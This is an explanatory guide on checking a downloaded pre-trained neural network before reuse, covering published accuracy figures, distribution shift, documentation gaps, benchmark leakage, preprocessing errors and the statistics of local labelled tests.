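# Checking a third-party pre-trained neural network before reuse: accuracy on your own data and inherited flaws

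## What a downloaded model is, and what its accuracy figure means

A pre-trained model is a neural network that someone has already trained and offered for reuse. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an animal, through many layers of arithmetic. The model's weights are the numbers in that arithmetic that training sets. During training, a program feeds examples to the network and adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Training a large network from scratch takes more data, hardware and money than most developers have, so they download one instead, usually with a published figure for how often it is right. Before reusing the network, a developer has to check whether that figure holds for their own data and whether the network carries flaws from its earlier training into the new system.

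### What the download contains

Online collections of models are called model zoos, hubs or registries. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, counted TensorFlow Hub, PyTorch Hub and the ONNX Model Zoo among the prominent ones, but the company Hugging Face's hub was by far the largest, with over 60,000 models. It has since grown about fiftyfold. A crawl on 28 February 2026, described in *Learning From the Best* (2026), returned 2,669,509 public model repositories, and the live counter on Hugging Face's *Models* page has since reached 3,192,960. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's own summer review, 85.6% of the models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of the repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. A developer who chooses a model outside that small group cannot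 count on earlier users to have already found its problems.

The architecture of a downloaded model specifies its layers and the operation each performs. The weights are the numerical values those operations use, and a file of weights for a given architecture is called a checkpoint. A configuration file lists settings such as the number of layers. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that the loading software builds the architecture from the configuration with random weights, then replaces them with the downloaded ones. Some models also include their own code, which runs on the developer's machine. The same guide distinguishes a bare model, which outputs only an internal numerical description of the input, from a model with a head, the final layers that turn this description into an answer for one task. A bare model has no accuracy at recognising animals or tumours until someone adds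 a head and trains it.

Image models also need preprocessing. The software resizes or crops each picture and rescales its pixel values to match the form of the network's training input. Hugging Face's *Image processors* documents a separate file for these settings. A developer who ignores these settings, or writes a substitute with a different scale, will often get worse answers without an error message. For some older models, the company keeps two versions of the preprocessing software because only one reproduces the original numerical outputs exactly. Owners can also change a model without changing its name. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes each model repository as a version-controlled folder, so a developer can record the identifier of the version tested and load that version later.

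### Use as is, and use after fine-tuning

A developer can run the model as is, on new inputs for the task it already performs, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to fit a new task, often with a new head. Most of the 12 practitioners whom Jiang and colleagues interviewed fine-tuned their models or built a new model on top of one. *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse* (Synovic, Ryzka and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference in the natural sciences, where about seven in ten of the 1,833 papers that reused a model modified it for a different task. About 17% fell under "deployment", which the study defined as making an existing model run in another software framework, so the category only roughly matches use as is. The shares are also approximate because a language model sorted the papers, using prompts that the researchers had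 checked against only 20 hand-labelled answers.

If a developer uses the model as is, the published accuracy figure describes the same function they will run, though on other data. Fine-tuning changes the weights and produces a new function, whose accuracy nobody has measured yet. The old figure is then at most a hint that the network has learned something useful, and it matters more which of its learned behaviors persist after the further training. A model's lineage, the series of earlier models from which it descends, can be long. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of Hugging Face downloads to models with two or more rounds of derivation behind them.

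### Accuracy is an average over a distribution

Let f be the model, x an input and y its correct label. A distribution, in this setting, specifies how often each combination of input and label turns up in some place: the X-rays of one hospital over a year, say. Accuracy is then a probability:

accuracy = P(f(x) = y), for pairs (x, y) drawn from the distribution.

A model's accuracy depends on both the model and the distribution of the data it is applied to, so "a 94% accurate model" is an incomplete description unless it specifies the data. The maker of a model estimates accuracy from a test set, a finite sample with known labels. In its *New Report* of February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two readings of such an estimate for language models. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions in the test, and generalized accuracy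 is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions were chosen, so two models can differ clearly on the benchmark without a clear difference in the population. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the test, and the data of a developer who reuses the model may not be similar.

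Accuracy also lumps all errors together. For a model that sorts images into positive (the thing is there) and negative (it is not), three further measures take them apart:

- Sensitivity is the share of truly positive images that the model marks as positive, P(f(x) = 1 | y = 1).
- Specificity is the share of truly negative images that it correctly passes as negative, P(f(x) = 0 | y = 0).
- Precision is the share of its positive predictions that are correct, P(y = 1 | f(x) = 1).

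Most such models output a score between 0 and 1, and the system predicts positive when the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more positives but also raises more false alarms, so sensitivity goes up as specificity goes down. AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on a threshold, is the chance that a random positive image gets a higher score than a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high AUC therefore does not show that the threshold is well chosen. A model can rank every positive above every negative and still miss every positive if all its scores are below the threshold.

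Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right. If a model is well calibrated, then 80% of the images with a score of 0.8 are positive. With more than two classes the word has several meanings, which *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) sets side by side: one can check only the highest score, each class separately, or the whole set of scores jointly, and a model can pass the first two checks and fail the last. Calibration matters for the threshold because it lets a developer derive one from the costs of errors. Calling an image positive when its calibrated score is s risks a false alarm with probability 1 − s, and calling it negative risks a miss with probability s. The cheaper choice is "positive" whenever s exceeds

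cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.1, not the usual 0.5.

### The same detector with common and with rare positives

Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity classifies 1,000 images from each of two places. The prevalence, or share of images that are positive, is 50% in one place and 2% in the other.

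| | Half positive | 2% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positives caught | 450 of 500 | 18 of 20 |
| False alarms | 100 of 500 | 196 of 980 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 80% |
| Precision | 450 of 550, or 82% | 18 of 214, or 8% |

The detector's error rate on each kind of image is unchanged, and its overall accuracy drops by only five points. Yet more than nine in ten alarms are now false, because there are so many more negatives than positives that false alarms on a fifth of the negatives far outnumber the 18 real finds. Accuracy is also a poor guide to usefulness at the second place because a program that marked every image as negative would reach 98% there and find no positives.

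Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on 30 public medical image tasks in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. They scored each network on a test set with equal classes, then on held-out images resampled so that the most common class outnumbered the rarest by up to ten to one. For the networks as trained, accuracy changed by as much as 0.18 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, by as much as 0.46. Calibration got worse as the class frequencies moved apart, and thresholds tuned on the balanced data were no longer the best. AUC and balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) stayed reliable. The resampling changed only prevalence, whereas a move to another hospital usually changes more. Of 53 publications that used the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

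A developer can correct this particular problem by recomputing the accuracy by hand from the sensitivity, the specificity and an estimate of the local prevalence: 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 80% = 80.2%. Godau and colleagues recommend a general form of this sum that weights each type of error. Their approach requires an estimate of the local prevalence but no new labels. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), the later journal version, adds that the prevalence can be estimated from data. These methods all assume that positives and negatives each look the same in the original test data and the developer's own data.

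### Three ways in which data can differ

Source data come from the distribution on which the model's maker trained and first tested it. Target data come from the setting in which the developer will use it. Any difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift. Write p for the source and q for the target. The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors either as p(x) p(y|x), inputs first and then labels given inputs, or as p(y) p(x|y), the other way round. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses these factors to define the main types of shift by the one that changes:

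- Covariate shift: p(x) p(y|x) becomes q(x) p(y|x).
- Label shift: p(y) p(x|y) becomes q(y) p(x|y).
- Concept shift: p(x) p(y|x) becomes p(x) q(y|x).

Under covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, but the correct label for a given input stays the same. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) simulates such a shift with PadChest, a collection of chest X-rays from two scanners, by varying the share of images from each. One scanner produced 40% of the collection and the other 60%. Suppose a model is right on 70% of the images from the less common scanner and 95% of the rest, which makes its accuracy on the whole collection 85%. At a clinic that has only the less common scanner, its accuracy is 70%, even though it does as well on that scanner's images as before. The 85% figure does not show how accurate the model would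 be at a clinic with a third type of scanner.

The detector with rare positives was a case of label shift, where the classes change in frequency but the inputs within each class look the same. For example, pneumonia may be common among one hospital's X-rays and rare among another's. Label shift keeps p(x|y) fixed but can change p(y|x), which is why calibration suffers. Suppose a model is calibrated for data where half the images are positive, and it gives an image a score of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Where only 2% of images are positive, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 2/98, so the correct score is about 0.075 and the image is probably negative.

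Concept shift is a change in the correct label for the same input. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) lists differences in annotation policy and annotator experience as sources, and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) adds changes in diagnostic criteria. If one hospital counts a faint shadow on the lung as pneumonia and another does not, a prediction of pneumonia for the same image is right at the first hospital and wrong at the second. Because the images may be identical, examining them without labels will not reveal the difference. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest type for any learned model, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels.

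Moving a model to a new setting rarely causes only one type of shift. A new hospital may have a different scanner, sicker patients and different labelling practices. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* also describes tumours that look different across scanners or populations, which changes p(x|y) and so breaks the assumption behind the prevalence correction above. A developer who applies that correction assumes that p(x|y) has not changed, and in general cannot check this without labels from the target.

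### What the reuser lacks

The maker of a model can look at its training data, score it again on a labelled test set from the same source, and consult a record of the training. Someone who downloads the finished weights usually can't do any of this. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier survey of 159,000 Hugging Face models, which found that only 14% disclosed their training datasets. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of 16 notable open models came with the description of its data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

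Without the training data, a developer cannot tell whether the test images were already among them, or which cameras and patient groups were missing. Methods that estimate accuracy on unlabelled target data commonly start from labelled source data, which a reuser often lacks. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026), for instance, reweights labelled source examples until they resemble the target. Authors often omit training logs as well, according to Jiang and colleagues, and *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (2026) lists unclear versioning among the things that make models hard to identify and compare. If nobody recorded the parent model, a developer who learns of a flaw in the parent won't know that the child may have inherited it.

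A developer therefore has to judge the model using several kinds of evidence, each of which is relevant to only some of the possible problems.

| What can be wrong | Example | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported figure | The published accuracy comes from test images that were also in the training data | Documentation of the test; a rerun of the original test |
| Faulty setup | The developer's code scales pixel values differently from the training code | A rerun on examples with known outputs; a labelled local test |
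| Distribution shift | A different scanner, rarer positives, other labelling rules | A labelled local test; comparisons across datasets; with further assumptions, estimates without labels |
| Weak subgroup | Good average accuracy, poor accuracy on night images | Separate tests on each subgroup |
| Flaw that survives fine-tuning | The network relies on a background feature that once went with the label | Tests of the fine-tuned model; experiments on inheritance; lineage |
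| Planted behaviour | A small sticker in the picture switches the prediction | Lineage and trust in the supplier; searches for hidden triggers |
| Harmful file | Loading the model runs malicious code | File format; malware scans; inspection of the code |

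## What published accuracy figures and documentation are worth

Developers usually find a model's accuracy on its model card, where the maker states the model's purpose, data, test results and limits. Nobody has to approve the card on Hugging Face, the largest hub. Taraghi, Dorcelus and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community*, describe the hub as open, meaning that contributors can publish a model without anyone first reviewing or verifying it. They also found that the amount of documentation had not grown over time, despite new tools for writing it.

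### What users worry about and what makers write down

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 producers, who publish language models on Hugging Face, and 95 consumers, who build such models into software on GitHub. Asked for the three main risks of reuse, 42.1% of consumers chose performance that does not match the claims, the most common choice. Only 22% of producers said they fully document 81–100% of the models they release, and about two-thirds named time pressure as a frequent obstacle. To verify a base model (one from which others are derived), 40% of consumers rely on the hub's tags and model cards, and only 14.7% audit the model manually or inspect its weights.

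These percentages measure reported concerns and habits, not how often models fall short. About 7% of the invited producers and 5% of the invited consumers replied, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply.

Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, examined the model cards of 300 of the 5,000 most downloaded fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face: the top 100 and a random 200 from the rest. In the random group, 73% of the cards gave evaluation numbers, but only 49% did in the top 100. Only three of the 300 cards reported results from more than one training run, and two said that the published model was the best of three runs. The best of several runs probably owes some of its score to luck, but the score does belong to the file that the developer downloads. It may not hold for someone who repeats the training on their own data. Choi and colleagues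 trained one language model 59 times on the same task, changing only the random seed. Most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five missed the required standard, and several scored close to chance.

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) covers the 500 most downloaded models that sort text into positive, negative and neutral sentiment. The researchers ran models as well as reading the cards. About 60% of the cards gave no score. Of the models with a usable score, about 88% did worse on three public datasets than their cards stated. On 1,000 Reddit comments, the mean F1 score was 0.41, against a mean of 0.74 in the cards, though the four people who labelled the comments agreed only moderately with one another. These results do not establish the paper's conclusion that developers overstated performance, because almost none of the cards named the test data behind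 their scores. The researchers had to substitute datasets from similar domains, where even an honest figure need not hold. The study is better evidence that published figures do not carry over to new data. Two popular shortcuts, download numbers and the completeness of the card, were of little use because neither had more than a weak correlation with performance.

### One name, several networks

A model's name may not identify the network. *Discrepancies among Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks* (Montes, Peerapatanapokin and colleagues, 2022) compared 36 image classification architectures that at least two of four model zoos offered under the same name. The zoos stated each model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection with 50,000 validation images. For 12 of the 35 architectures with comparable figures, the highest and lowest stated accuracies differed by more than 0.96 percentage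 points. The largest gap was 2.62 points, or about 1,300 images. Torchvision's ResNet V1 101 had a higher stated accuracy (77.37%) than the larger ResNet V1 152 from Keras (76.6%), so the choice of zoo could matter more than the choice of network.

Some of the zoos offered different versions of a model under the same name. The ONNX zoo had listed SqueezeNet 1.1 as SqueezeNet 1.0, which needs more than twice as much computation. The original paper on ResNet V2 specifies images of 224 × 224 pixels, but TensorFlow's zoo offered versions that take 299 × 299. Montes and colleagues compared the zoos' stated figures without rerunning the models, so they could not establish that any figure was false. Two correct figures may differ because two teams trained their networks separately. A developer should still record the zoo, the version and the input size along with the model's name.

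### Test settings that nobody recorded

A score also depends on how the test was run. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, checked about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, or standard tests, for the few basic settings needed to repeat the test. For language models, these include the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, and the maximum length of an answer. At least one such setting was missing for 96.5% of the results. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside party had reported on the same model and benchmark. The outside parties supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

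For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so readers had no other score to compare it with. Several organizations had reported the same metric in 181 groups of results, and in 94 of those groups (51.9%) the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Across all combinations with more than one reporting party, the share was only 7.2%, so the rate depends heavily on which reports are considered comparable. A difference does not show which party was right, and the threshold does not account for sampling error.

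For *EvalCards*, a separate project with a similar name, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and then tried to summarise the published tests of three models. For many scores of Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemini Flash 2.0, they could not tell which metric was used or how the prompts were formatted. Qwen's developers said they had trained on 119 languages but did not clearly state which of these they had tested. Even for OLMo 2, whose developers publish more than most, the researchers often had to look up the metric in other papers.

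Tables that rank several models may also mix scores from different test procedures. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on language models with downloadable weights. Twenty-two of them took some or all of the competitors' scores from other reports, and only eight reran the competitors under one setup. A two-point lead in such a table may therefore come from a difference in test procedure. Only eight of the 40 reports included any third-party evaluation.

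### When the test was in the training data

A correct and well-documented score can still mislead if the model trained on the test's own examples. Researchers call this leakage or contamination. It can happen by accident, because makers of large models collect training data from the web, where many tests are public. The model can then recall an answer that it could not have worked out. Suppose that a share c of the test has leaked, that the model gets every leaked item right, and that its accuracy on unseen items is a. The test will then give an accuracy of

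c + (1 − c)a,

which is too high by c(1 − a). If a fifth of the test has leaked and the accuracy on unseen items is 70%, the published figure will be 76%.

One way to detect leakage is to write a new test of the same kind and compare the scores. *NitiBench+* (2026) describes an early case, GSM1k, a private re-creation of a public arithmetic test. Several model families scored up to 13% lower on the private version. *VeRA* (February 2026) tested 16 models on new versions of the problems in four benchmarks. The average score hardly changed in two comparisons (+0.35 and −1.04 points), but new versions of problems from AIME, a well-known American mathematics competition, revealed familiarity with particular published problems. Leakage therefore seems to depend on how widely a test has circulated.

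*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports larger drops for two language models tested on 89 programming tasks and on versions of those tasks with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% and 68.0%. Some of the altered tasks may be harder, so the drops do not prove that either model was trained on the original tasks.

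A second experiment in the same paper gives more direct evidence. The researchers gave four base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let each model keep writing after its answer. Some went on to produce further questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of that text was in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the programming test HumanEval this way, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%. When the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks dropped from 85.17 to 68.55, and it fell from first to last among the four. This correction penalizes a model for items it might have solved anyway, and it can miss items that the model benefited from seeing but did not recite word for word.

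There is no standard correction for leakage in published scores. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined bug-fixing benchmarks and estimated that leakage accounted for up to 55.9% of the ten leading entries' scores on one benchmark, but no more than 11.8% on another.

A published test score can also be too high even if the test data was kept out of training. This can happen when a maker trains many versions with different settings and publishes the one that scores best on the test. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes this as common practice. If twenty models each have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors on a test of 1,000 images, the best will score about 82.4% on average, by luck alone. The effect is often smaller in practice because models for the same benchmark tend to make similar predictions.

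Private local data largely avoid both problems. A model cannot have been trained on photographs that never left the developer's own storage or that were taken after the model's release. *NitiBench+* uses the same principle for its leaderboard by publishing one part of the test and keeping another secret, so that an unusually high score on the public part is a warning. A developer loses this protection if the local images come from a public collection or have been posted online. Repeatedly adjusting a model to improve its score on the same local images brings back the problem of choosing by test score.

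### Rerunning the published test

The first practical check is to rerun the published test, or part of it, with the preprocessing that the maker states and the same version of the weights, test data and metric. This needs no new labels. If the whole test is too large, a random sample is enough, with an allowance for sampling error. The first thousand files may not be representative, because many image collections are sorted by class. Saving the prediction for every image is useful, since two runs can have equal accuracy and be wrong on different images.

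A lower score in the rerun does not prove that the maker exaggerated. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) describes how a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search, replaced self-reported scores from model cards with verified ones. The BGE models had seemed much worse than their published scores until the maintainers added support for the short prefixes, such as "query:", that some embedding models need before each text. The maintainers could then reproduce the published scores. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) compared local reruns of three language models on fourteen benchmarks with the official records, item by item. The researchers traced one mismatch to software that had changed the order of the rows. On another benchmark, about 92% of the item scores agreed, which fits the randomness in how such models choose words. An image classifier usually makes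 predictions without a random step, so its rerun should come closer.

With image models, many mismatches come from preprocessing. Dakkak, Li and colleagues (2020), in *MLModelScope*, introduced one error at a time and measured accuracy on the whole ImageNet validation set:

| Model | Correct setup | Wrong colour order | No cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 78.41% | 67.44% | 78.27% |
| MobileNet 1.0 | 73.27% | 59.22% | 71.26% |
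| ResNet50-V1 | 77.38% | 63.21% | 75.87% |
| VGG16 | 73.23% | 59.17% | 71.71% |

The colour error is easy to make. An image file holds red, green and blue values for each pixel, and most software loads them in that order, but the popular library OpenCV loads blue first. Both orders produce data of the same shape, so the network runs without an error even if red and blue are swapped and an orange fox is processed as a blue one. An accuracy of 63% is still far better than guessing for a thousand-class model, so a developer who had not seen the published figure might take 63% for the model's true accuracy.

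Cropping errors reduce accuracy less. The standard setup for Inception-V3 keeps the central 87.5% of the picture and resizes it to 299 × 299 pixels. Several formulas can calculate the new pixel values from the old ones. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) found that two common libraries produce different pixels even with the same formula, and that the differences are enough to cause some wrong predictions. Software that decodes compressed images also varies, and *SysNoise* (2023) reports a drop in accuracy when the decoder differs from the one used in training.

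Pixel values normally range from 0 for black to 255 for white. The setup for Inception-V3 subtracts 127.5 and divides by 127.5, so black becomes −1 and white becomes 1. If a developer divides by 255 instead, black becomes 0, the value that stood for mid-grey during training. Every picture then reaches the network too pale and with half the contrast, and no error message appears.

Errors can also arise after the network runs, because a classifier outputs a class number that a separate list translates into a name. Kadasi and colleagues found that 23% of the sentiment models they examined used ambiguous labels such as "LABEL_0" without explaining them. If a model is right on 90% of each of three equally common classes and divides its errors evenly between the other two, swapping "positive" and "negative" lowers its measured accuracy to (90% + 5% + 5%) / 3, or 33%, the same as guessing. With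 a thousand equally common classes, swapping two would change the overall accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and only the results for those two classes would reveal the mistake.

Quantization makes a network smaller and faster by storing its numbers with fewer bits. If a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, 8 bits allow 256 values about 0.008 apart, and 4 bits allow only 16 values about 0.13 apart. Rounding each weight to the nearest value introduces errors that pass through the later layers and can change the answer for images close to the border between two classes. A published accuracy figure for the original weights therefore does not cover a quantized copy, which needs its own test. Rounding errors can also combine with errors from image decoding and resizing, which small devices often do differently from the training system. *RobustMQ* (2023) therefore tests quantized models with three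 image decoders and seven resizing methods.

If the rerun matches the published figure, the developer very probably has the right weights and a working setup, and the maker reported the result correctly. A match is no evidence against leakage, because a model that has memorised the test data will repeat its high score. It also does not rule out small errors. Inception-V3 lost only 0.14 points without cropping, and Dakkak and colleagues warn of "silent errors" that affect only a few inputs.

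When the scores do not match, the size of the gap can help identify the cause. A result near random guessing suggests the wrong label order, a loss of ten to fifteen points is typical of the wrong colour order, and a loss of one or two points may come from cropping or resizing. The developer can then run the maker's own code on the same images, compare the pixel values that reach the network, and change one step at a time. If the maker's code also scores below the published figure, the weights or the test data may be a different version, or the figure may be wrong. Where the card does not name a test set, as with almost all of the sentiment models, the developer cannot rerun the test and has little reason to rely on the figure. The developer can then check the setup only against examples for which the maker has published the model's exact outputs.

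## Measuring accuracy on a labelled sample of your own data

Once a rerun has shown that the model works on its maker's data, the developer can measure its accuracy on their own data by labelling a sample of local images and counting the correct predictions. Most mistakes in this measurement come from choosing the images badly, labelling them wrongly or concluding too much from a small sample.

### The test, step by step

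The developer first defines the target population, the full set of inputs that the result should describe. An example is "every frame that our 50 cameras record between May and October". "Our wildlife photographs" would be too vague because it doesn't specify whether to count frames without an animal, which may be the majority on a motion-triggered camera. The definition should also include only inputs that reach the model. If a filter first discards most empty frames, the population is the frames that pass the filter.

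The developer next lists every eligible file and selects a sample with a random number generator, so that each file has the same chance of being chosen. The sample can represent only what is on the list, so a sample of pictures from last summer gives no information about the network's accuracy in snow.

People then label the sampled images without seeing the model's predictions, because they could easily accept a plausible answer shown on the screen. If two people label each image independently and a third settles disagreements, the developer also learns how often the correct label is in doubt. The labellers need a rule for images that nobody can identify, because leaving them out removes hard cases and tends to raise the score. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images are unidentifiable and the model is right on 880 of the other 950. Its accuracy is 92.6% on the labelled images but could be anywhere from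 88% to 93% on the whole sample.

The developer writes down the metric and the pass mark before looking at any predictions. Otherwise, the developer may be tempted to report whichever metric came out best, which inflates the result in the same way as publishing the best of several models. The pass mark can be based on how much harm errors would do or on the performance of whatever the model would replace.

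The developer then runs the model with the same weights, preprocessing and threshold that it will have in use. If the developer changes any of these after a disappointing result, the changed system needs a test on fresh images. The final report gives the raw count, the population and a confidence interval, which is the range of true accuracies that fit the count reasonably well.

### Unrepresentative images and wrong labels

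Developers often use images that are already labelled instead of a random sample. Suppose half of an archive is clear and half is blurred, and the model is right on 95% of the clear images and 75% of the blurred ones, or 85% overall. Staff have labelled 40% of the clear images but only 10% of the blurred ones, because blurred images take longer to label. Four-fifths of the labelled images are therefore clear, and the measured accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75% = 91%. Labelling more images in the same proportions would narrow the confidence interval around 91% but would not bring the estimate closer to 85%.

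If the developer knows each image's chance of having a label, weighting by the inverse of that chance removes the bias. Each labelled clear image counts 1/0.4 = 2.5 times and each blurred one 1/0.1 = 10 times, which brings the estimate back to 85%. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend this weighting to cases where the labelled images also come from another place. Let L be the model's loss on a case (1 for an error and 0 otherwise, say), D = 1 if the case has a label and 0 if not, and π(x) the chance that a source case with features x has one. With p for the source distribution and q for the target, as before, the expected loss in the target is the source average of

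q(x)/p(x) × D/π(x) × L.

The first factor corrects for the change of place and the second for the selective labelling. In tests on eICU, a database of health records, an estimator built on this result came closer to the true loss than methods that corrected only one of the two problems. The formula assumes that labelling is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded features, and that the two places differ only by covariate shift. Ulichney and Coston point out that neither assumption can be tested directly from the data. If doctors order a biopsy partly because of something they noticed but did not record, the weighted result is still biased. Developers need neither assumption if they label a random sample from their own population.

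Wrong labels bias the result in a different way. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give a formula for graders that sometimes make mistakes. They wrote it with language models in mind but note that it also covers crowdworkers who label in place of experts. Let a be the model's true accuracy, s the chance that the grading marks a right answer as right, and t the chance that it marks a wrong answer as wrong. The measured accuracy then differs from the true one by

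(1 − t)(1 − a) − (1 − s)a.

In a two-class task where 5% of the labels are wrong at random, a model with a true accuracy of 95% will score 90.5%, and one with a true accuracy of 70% will score 68%. Random label errors lower the scores of good models more than those of poor ones, which makes the gap between them look smaller. If the labellers can see the predictions, the score will be too high instead. For example, if they accept every right answer and half of the wrong ones, a model with a true accuracy of 90% will score 95%.

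### How much a count can establish

If a model is right on k of n independent, randomly chosen images, the natural estimate of its accuracy is p̂ = k/n. The Wilson interval consists of every true accuracy a for which the observed p̂ is within z standard errors, that is, for which

|p̂ − a| ≤ z √(a(1 − a)/n).

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in a, and its two roots are the limits of the interval:

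( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n).

With z = 1.96, about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true accuracy. For 90 correct out of 100, the midpoint is (0.9 + 0.0192)/1.0384 = 0.885 and the half-width is 0.060.

| Correct | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 69.9% to 97.2% |
| 90 of 100 | 82.6% to 94.5% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88.0% to 91.7% |

All three samples give an estimate of 90%. Ten times as many images make the interval about three times narrower, because its width is roughly proportional to 1/√n. The more familiar formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), fails when the model makes no mistakes. For 100 correct out of 100, it gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 96.3% to 100%.

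For each metric, n is the number of images used to calculate it. Sensitivity uses only the positive images. In the earlier example with 2% positives, a random sample of 1,000 images contained only 20 positives, so the sensitivity estimate has the wide interval in the first row of the table.

A developer can require the lower limit of the interval to be above the pass mark. With a pass mark of 85%, a model that gets 900 out of 1,000 images right passes, but one that gets 90 out of 100 right does not. Under this rule, even good models often fail small tests. A model with a true accuracy of 90% has only about a one-in-three chance of passing a test with 100 images, and the test needs about 360 images to raise that chance to 80%. Failing a small test is therefore weak evidence that a model's accuracy is below the pass mark.

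When a model makes no errors in the test, the developer can use the rule of three to estimate how high its true error rate could still be. A model with true error rate e gets n independent cases right in a row with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. After 300 independent cases without an error, the developer can therefore rule out error rates well above 1%, but not a rate near 1%. A model that is wrong on one image in a hundred would still get all 300 right about one time in twenty, and it would make about 10,000 errors a year in a system that processes a million images a year.

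### Images from the same camera or patient

These calculations treat each image as a separate piece of evidence, but images often come in groups, such as a burst of frames of one deer or several scans of one patient. If the model mistakes a tree stump for a bear, it will probably do so in every frame from that camera.

Let m be the number of images in each group, and let ρ be the correlation between the model's results (right or wrong) on two images from the same group. The variance of the measured accuracy is then larger than for independent images by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

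1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For 1,000 images in 50 groups of 20 with ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The sample carries as much information as 1,000/6.7, or about 149, independent images. If the model is right on 900 of the 1,000, the interval widens from 88.0%–91.7% to roughly 84.1%–93.9%, so the model no longer meets a pass mark of 85%.

Adding images from the same groups hardly helps. A sample from k groups can never be worth more than k/ρ independent images, so even unlimited frames from those 50 cameras would be worth only 167. The same 1,000 labels spread over 500 cameras, two frames each, would be worth about 769.

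Developers rarely know ρ in advance, but they can account for the grouping afterwards with a bootstrap. They draw 50 groups at random from the 50 in the sample, allowing repeats, and recompute the accuracy on the groups drawn. They repeat this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results is an approximate 95% confidence interval for the accuracy. The interval is unreliable with only a handful of groups, because five hospitals, for example, are too few to show how much accuracy varies between hospitals.

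If the system will run at new sites or on new patients, the developer should draw sites or patients at random, rather than individual images. Testing many images from two convenient hospitals measures accuracy only at those two hospitals. When sites differ in size, labelling the same number of images at each gives every site equal weight. To estimate accuracy over all images, the developer has to weight each site's result by the number of images the site produces.

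Grouping also matters when the developer uses part of the labelled data for fine-tuning or for choosing a threshold. Suppose the developer randomly assigns 70% of the 1,000 images to a tuning set and the other 30% to a test set. Practically every test image will then share its group with images in the tuning set. A fine-tuned network can learn to associate a camera's background or a patient's anatomy with its usual label, which will raise the test score. The score then measures accuracy on cameras or patients already in the tuning set. To measure accuracy on new ones, the developer has to put all images from a camera or patient in the same set.

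### Rare classes

A simple random sample contains few examples of a rare class. Stratified sampling divides the population into parts, or strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. The strata have to be based on something known before labelling, such as the camera or the date, since nobody yet knows the true class.

Suppose a rare species lives mainly in a wetland, where 1,000 of 10,000 photographs were taken. It appears in 10% of the wetland pictures and 0.1% of the others. A random sample of 500 would contain about five pictures of it on average. If the developer instead labels 250 pictures from the wetland and 250 from elsewhere, the sample would contain about 25 on average.

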